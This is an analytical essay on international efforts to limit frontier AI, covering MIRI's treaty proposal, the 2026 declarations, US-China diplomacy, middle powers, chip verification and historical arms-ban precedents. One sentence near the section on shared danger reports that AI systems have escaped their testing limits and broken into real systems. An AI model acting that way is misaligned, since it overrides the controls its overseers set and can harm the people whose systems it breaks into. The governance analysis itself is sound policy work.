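The strictest proposals come from outside government. In September 2025 more than 200 scientists, politicians and other public figures signed a Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, wants to halt progress towards artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than humans at almost everything. Under its plan, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the computing power used to train a model, track chips to enforce the cap, and outlaw some research. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, cites the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the CCW as precedents.

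Other plans start with the middle powers, states with considerable influence but far less AI capacity than the two leaders. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes that they form a coalition and use trade restrictions to press all other states, including the superpowers, to accept a verification scheme such as MIRI's.

Governments have signed two milder texts, neither of which caps what anyone may build. On 21 September 2026 leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release, and UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". On 9 November nine governments and nine companies,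 including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch government, 2026). They promised common methods for evaluating models, incident reporting and mechanisms to shut models down. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth.

The United Nations has set up a scientific panel on AI, which assesses evidence, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where member states discuss it. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. Neither body can bind a government. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* warns that the panel will be useful only if it balances scientific independence with political legitimacy.

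The United States and China signed neither declaration. At a summit in Washington in September, Donald Trump said he would leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is", while Xi Jinping called for AI to stay "under human control" (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). The two governments did agree to hold what the White House called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". They will also open a channel for AI-related incidents, according to Wu's (2026) *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. Still, fears about cybersecurity led the US administration to provide for voluntary government scrutiny of frontier models before release, according to Chesterman's *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026).

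### Threat: who gains if the leaders are bound

In the weapons talks, governments that lacked the technology and faced a stronger rival had the most to gain from limits. For frontier AI, nearly every government is in that position. Advanced chips and computing power are mainly in the United States and China (Chatham House, *Can the UN close the global AI gap?*, 2026). American private investment in AI was nearly $286 billion in 2025, compared with a reported $12.4 billion in China, although the Chinese figure leaves out much state funding (both figures are cited in Brookings' *Middle power AI agency*).

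*Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) describes the choice mid-sized economies face. If they adopt American or Chinese systems, they become dependent on a supplier that can withhold its best models or impose bad terms. If they don't, they may fall behind economically and militarily. A limit that bound the leading countries would ease both problems, and mid-sized economies would give up little by accepting it, since few of them could reach the frontier soon.

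That could change if mid-sized economies pool their resources to develop advanced AI together, as the *Blueprint* recommends. A state that joined such a project would have more to lose from a cap, so joint development undermines the plan for middle powers to push for limits. Canada is already pursuing some of both. It signed both declarations, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* reports that its government has put building sovereign AI capacity ahead of a comprehensive AI law. India objects that a weapons treaty would fix a technology gap in place, and the same objection may spread to limits on frontier AI as more countries invest.

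Glaser's argument suggests that China should be keener on limits than the United States because it is somewhat behind. Xi's and Trump's remarks fit that, but they don't commit either country to anything, and China may want limits less if it expects to catch up.

Border threats affect positions on frontier AI differently than positions on autonomous weapons. Estonia fears Russia, which doesn't lead in frontier AI, so a cap would mainly restrain the United States, Estonia's protector. A threatened government might well prefer an unrestrained American lead. Chesterman observes that many governments have quietly tolerated Ukraine's use of autonomous weapons out of sympathy for its cause, which suggests that they judge a technology partly by who holds it. Estonia, Latvia, Finland, Norway and Moldova nevertheless signed the September call, though Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine were not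 among the original signatories.

### Allies that sign what Washington will not

The table counts the governments that signed at least one of the two declarations, using the lists published in September and November 2026. Both declarations were open to later signatures.

| Group | Signed at least one |
|---|---|
| NATO members bordering Russia, Belarus or Ukraine | 4 of 9 (44%) |
| Other NATO members, without the United States | 9 of 22 (41%) |
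| Australia, Japan, the Philippines and South Korea | 2 of 4 |
| All other UN members | 9 of 157 (6%) |

Fifteen of the 35 main American allies signed a text that Washington did not, and NATO members on the eastern flank were about as likely to sign as the rest of the alliance. The gap between allies and everyone else reflects who was invited more than who is an ally. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) describes Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, texting fellow leaders to recruit them, and Canada's Mark Carney replying within ten minutes: "Of course. We're in." Rich countries have long dominated diplomacy on AI. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that about a hundred states were party to none of the seven main initiatives.

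Australia, Estonia, Japan and the United Kingdom were among the twelve opponents of a binding instrument on autonomous weapons, yet each signed one of the two AI texts. So opposition to a weapons treaty doesn't predict opposition to oversight of frontier AI, at least while the oversight is voluntary. Estonia and Latvia did not sign the A Coruña declaration on military AI in February after the United States declined to. If fear of offending Washington kept them from signing then, it did not stop them in September.

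Allies would find a binding limit much harder to support than a declaration, because they depend on American chips, cloud services and models as well as American troops. The best evidence on costly restrictions suggests that allies would follow Washington. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan tightened their export controls on chipmaking machines after American pressure. A middle-power coalition that relied on trade restrictions would ask both countries to use the same leverage against the United States. It is hard to imagine Estonia agreeing to that while American soldiers help to defend it.

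A US-led coalition would avoid this conflict. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed one to G7 leaders in June 2026, but the meeting ended without a binding outcome, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. Such a group could include nearly all the allies, but it would not settle how to bind China.

### Developers, data centres and chips instead of arms firms

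The closest equivalent in AI to a large arms exporter is a country with a frontier developer. The United States fits the pattern from the weapons talks, since it has the most to lose and resists most openly. France, where Mistral is based, did not sign the September call, as Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* noted at the time. Seven weeks later, France hosted the Paris declaration, which Mistral signed. The September call was for "mandatory pre-deployment testing", while developers in Paris agreed to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

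This looks like industry influence, but other explanations are possible. France had been organising its own initiative at the UN and may have wanted its own text. The Paris signatories also promised shutdown mechanisms and protection for whistleblowers, which the September call did not mention. Canada, which also has a model developer, Cohere, signed both.

Unlike arms makers, some AI companies ask for rules. At a UN Security Council meeting in September, OpenAI's Sam Altman said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them under control, and Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). Støre told a Norwegian news agency that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms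 companies had said they were losing control of their products (Digi.no, *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet*, 2026).

Chesterman is sceptical, writing that technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory but oppose specific proposals in practice. Amodei's proposal is fairly specific, though. According to Ryan's summary in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (2026), it would let governments block or reverse the release of a powerful model if independent assessors found unacceptable risks. The companies are also divided. Scott reported in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) that Google and Meta had not signed the Paris text a day after its launch.

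Supplier countries have taken different positions. The Netherlands, whose company ASML makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, signed both texts, while South Korea, which makes much of the memory in AI systems, signed neither. Norway and the United Arab Emirates both want to host large data centres, and both signed the September call. These few cases suggest that an interest in selling to AI companies does not stop a government from supporting oversight. Supplier governments might still not support a cap that cut orders.

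### Where the comparison breaks

Dozens of countries can build an attack drone, but very few companies can train a frontier model. Chesterman stresses that a few firms in a few jurisdictions control the computing power, the cloud services and the models themselves. American export controls have kept advanced chips from companies that wanted to buy them, so Newman (2026) goes too far in arguing, in *The table Carney wants a seat at?*, that private firms rather than states are now writing the rules of the AI era. Because frontier development is so concentrated, a treaty among a hundred countries that have no frontier developer would restrict almost nothing, while two governments acting together could restrict most of the field.

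Verification should also be easier than for autonomous weapons. An inspector cannot see whether a drone's software lets it choose its own targets, but a large training run needs many thousands of specialised chips, which few factories can make. Governments could count them at the factory and again in the data centre. The chance that a limit binds the rival, p in the earlier calculation, could therefore be higher. However, inspectors would learn little about what the chips compute by counting them, and better algorithms let developers do more with the same hardware. MIRI's plan restricts research for this reason, but research is much harder to observe than chips.

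Limits on frontier AI would cost more than limits on autonomous weapons, because armies are the main customers for those weapons, while frontier models also write software and help scientists. According to Brookings, capital spending by five American technology companies was expected to exceed $700 billion in 2026, much of it for AI infrastructure. A government that accepted a cap would risk some of that investment as well as military advantage. MIRI's proposal would let people keep using today's models, which reduces the immediate cost, but investors are paying for future ones.

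### If the danger is shared

The largest difference from autonomous weapons is that frontier AI may endanger the country that builds it. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, said at the July release of its preliminary report that science cannot guarantee that more capable systems will not cause catastrophic harm, either on their own or in the hands of malicious users, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Autonomous weapons can also malfunction, but few governments see their own drones as a threat to their survival.

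This changes the earlier calculation. With B = 10, C = 4 and L = 6, a government needed a 62.5% chance that the limit would bind its rival. Suppose that each leading state's own systems also pose a danger to everyone, and that removing one state's share of it is worth S = 4 on the same invented scale. A government that accepts the limit gains S from its own restraint whatever the rival does, and another S if the rival complies. The break-even chance becomes

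(C + L − S) / (B + S + L) = 6/20 = 30%.

If S were above 10, the government would gain from restraint even if its rival ignored the limit.

Suppose the rivalry worsens, so that B, C and L all grow by half. The break-even chance rises from 30% to 39% because the danger from the machines has not grown along with the rivalry, whereas it would stay at 62.5% if there were no shared danger. A shared danger should therefore make both rivals more willing to accept limits, but bitter rivals would still need more convincing than mild ones. This is an untested inference from the arithmetic.

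It also assumes that the government believes in the danger and that its own restraint would reduce it. If leaders in Washington think a Chinese company will build the same dangerous system a few months later, S is close to zero for them, and they face an ordinary arms race. Most middle powers have no frontier systems to restrain, so S adds to their side only through the rival's compliance.

History gives limited support to the idea that shared danger produces agreement. Chesterman argues that major international institutions have needed a crisis, as the United Nations needed the Second World War. He cites the Montreal Protocol on ozone as swift action without a war, and climate change as slow action despite clear science. AI systems have recently escaped their testing limits and broken into real systems, so leaders may already have had their warning. The incident channel between the United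 States and China could be a first response. Washington and Moscow agreed on a hotline and a ban on most nuclear tests only after the Cuban missile crisis brought them close to nuclear war. They agreed on the hotline eight months after the crisis, in June 1963, and signed the test ban that August.

### Three weapons that governments limited early

Governments have rarely restricted a weapon before its widespread use, and the main cases show why some attempts lasted. In 1868, at Russia's invitation, 19 states agreed in St Petersburg to give up bullets that exploded inside the body. The declaration was narrow, and in the 1890s Britain began making bullets at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, that expanded without exploding. Critics said these bullets broke the spirit of the declaration. In 1899 other governments extended the ban to expanding bullets, partly because they expected the extension to burden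 mainly Britain. By 1907 Britain had accepted it to protect its reputation.

By contrast, the five-year ban on bombing from the air, adopted in 1899, lapsed partly because France, Germany and Italy had each made progress in aeronautics and expected to benefit. Britain had refused to ratify the ban in 1899, but wanted to extend it in 1907 because aircraft threatened its naval supremacy. This is good historical evidence that governments' positions depend on whether they expect to benefit from a technology. It supports the inference that middle powers will become less keen on a cap as they build up their own AI industries.

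Sweden and Switzerland began campaigning against blinding lasers in 1986. Many governments thought such weapons were science fiction until two models went on sale in early 1995. Campaigners compared the injuries to those caused by gas in the First World War. The United States cancelled its own programme that year, and the CCW adopted the ban within months.

Frontier AI has something like the lasers' visible warning, but it is far more useful than a blinding laser. In that respect it resembles aircraft in 1907 more than balloons in 1899. The history of the bullet bans suggests that a narrow agreement, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, could grow into a wider one, but slowly. Britain accepted the wider bullet ban 39 years after St Petersburg, while frontier developers replace their models within months.

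### Tying obligations to the rival's accession

If a limit takes effect only once a named rival has joined, no state is bound while its rival is not, so the loss L disappears. This should matter most to governments under threat. The eastern-flank states might have stayed in the mine ban if it had bound them only while Russia was also a member.

The St Petersburg Declaration had a clause of this kind. At Britain's insistence, the declaration applied only in wars between its parties. This kept Britain in the agreement but left it free to use explosive bullets in its colonial wars, so the treaty did not protect the people who already had the least protection.

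The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is a more worrying case. It enters into force only when 44 named states have ratified it, and thirty years later nine of them, including the United States and China, have not. Each can wait for the others to ratify first. A frontier AI treaty could stall in the same way if it required ratification by the United States and China, the two leaders in the field, but it would restrict very little if it did not.

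Trade restrictions are one way to stop states from waiting. The Montreal Protocol barred its parties from trading the controlled chemicals with countries outside it, and nearly every country joined. But the United States, a leading producer, supported that treaty from the start. The proposed middle-power coalition would have to apply similar pressure to the world's two largest economies, and both could retaliate. Its best chance would come when one of them already wanted a limit and needed help persuading the other.

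### Verifying before anyone is bound

Governments could also agree on how to measure compliance, and test the methods, before they accept limits. Amodei asked the Security Council for such evaluation and verification systems, and the Paris signatories promised common evaluation tools. A state that fears cheating could then estimate p from experience.

A good precedent is the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited the size of underground nuclear tests. Washington doubted that it could measure Soviet explosions accurately and did not ratify the treaty at first. In 1988 each side let the other's scientists measure a test at its own site, and in 1990 both governments ratified the treaty with detailed rules on verification. The joint measurements helped, but relations between the two countries were also improving quickly, so the case is consistent with Gray's argument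 too.

Sixteen years is too long for frontier AI, and governments will guard their models. Türkiye's refusal to let anyone demand source code for drones suggests that states would resist inspection of far more valuable software. Counting chips and checking large data centres from outside would reveal less about the models, so states would probably accept these methods more easily. Allied governments could test them on each other now. Britain and Norway would be natural candidates because they agreed in November to cooperate on computing, defence and AI security (Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

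### Negotiating without a veto

Russia helped to weaken the CCW's November 2026 mandate, which gives supporters of frontier AI limits a strong reason to avoid forums that decide by consensus. The Security Council is no better, since the United States and China can each veto its decisions. Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026), but the G20 also works by consensus and includes both countries.

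The 1997 mine ban, which came out of a separate conference, did much good without the United States, Russia and China because many of the countries where mines were killing people joined. But a frontier AI treaty without the United States and China, the two leaders in the field, would not cover most frontier models.

A forum without a veto is more useful for rules that members can enforce at their own borders. The EU adopted its AI Act without US or Chinese approval, and the Act applies to foreign companies that sell models in the EU. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urges Britain to help middle powers work together, and shared rules on market access would be a realistic place to start. Such rules cannot stop a company from training a dangerous model and keeping it for its own use. They would also work less well in a small coalition, because some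 companies might be able to afford to leave its market.

### Writing the text before settling its legal form

The CCW's expert group left the legal form of an agreement open, which kept opponents of a treaty in the negotiations and let the group agree on a definition of autonomous weapons. But the opponents still cut the parts of the text they disliked and refused a binding agreement at the end. Postponing the argument over legal form helps only with governments whose main objection is uncertainty about what they would be signing.

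Rules can have influence even if no state adopts them. In 1923 a commission of jurists wrote the Hague Rules of Air Warfare, which prohibited bombing to terrorise civilians. No state ratified them, but the League of Nations cited them when it condemned the bombing of Spanish and Chinese cities in the 1930s, and a Tokyo court treated them as customary law in 1963, when it ruled on the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Campaigners can reasonably take this as a reason to draft precise limits on frontier AI now, while the leading states refuse to sign anything. But the rules did not protect cities from bombing between 1939 and 1945, and a text that courts came to respect forty years later would be of little use if a frontier system caused a catastrophe in the meantime.
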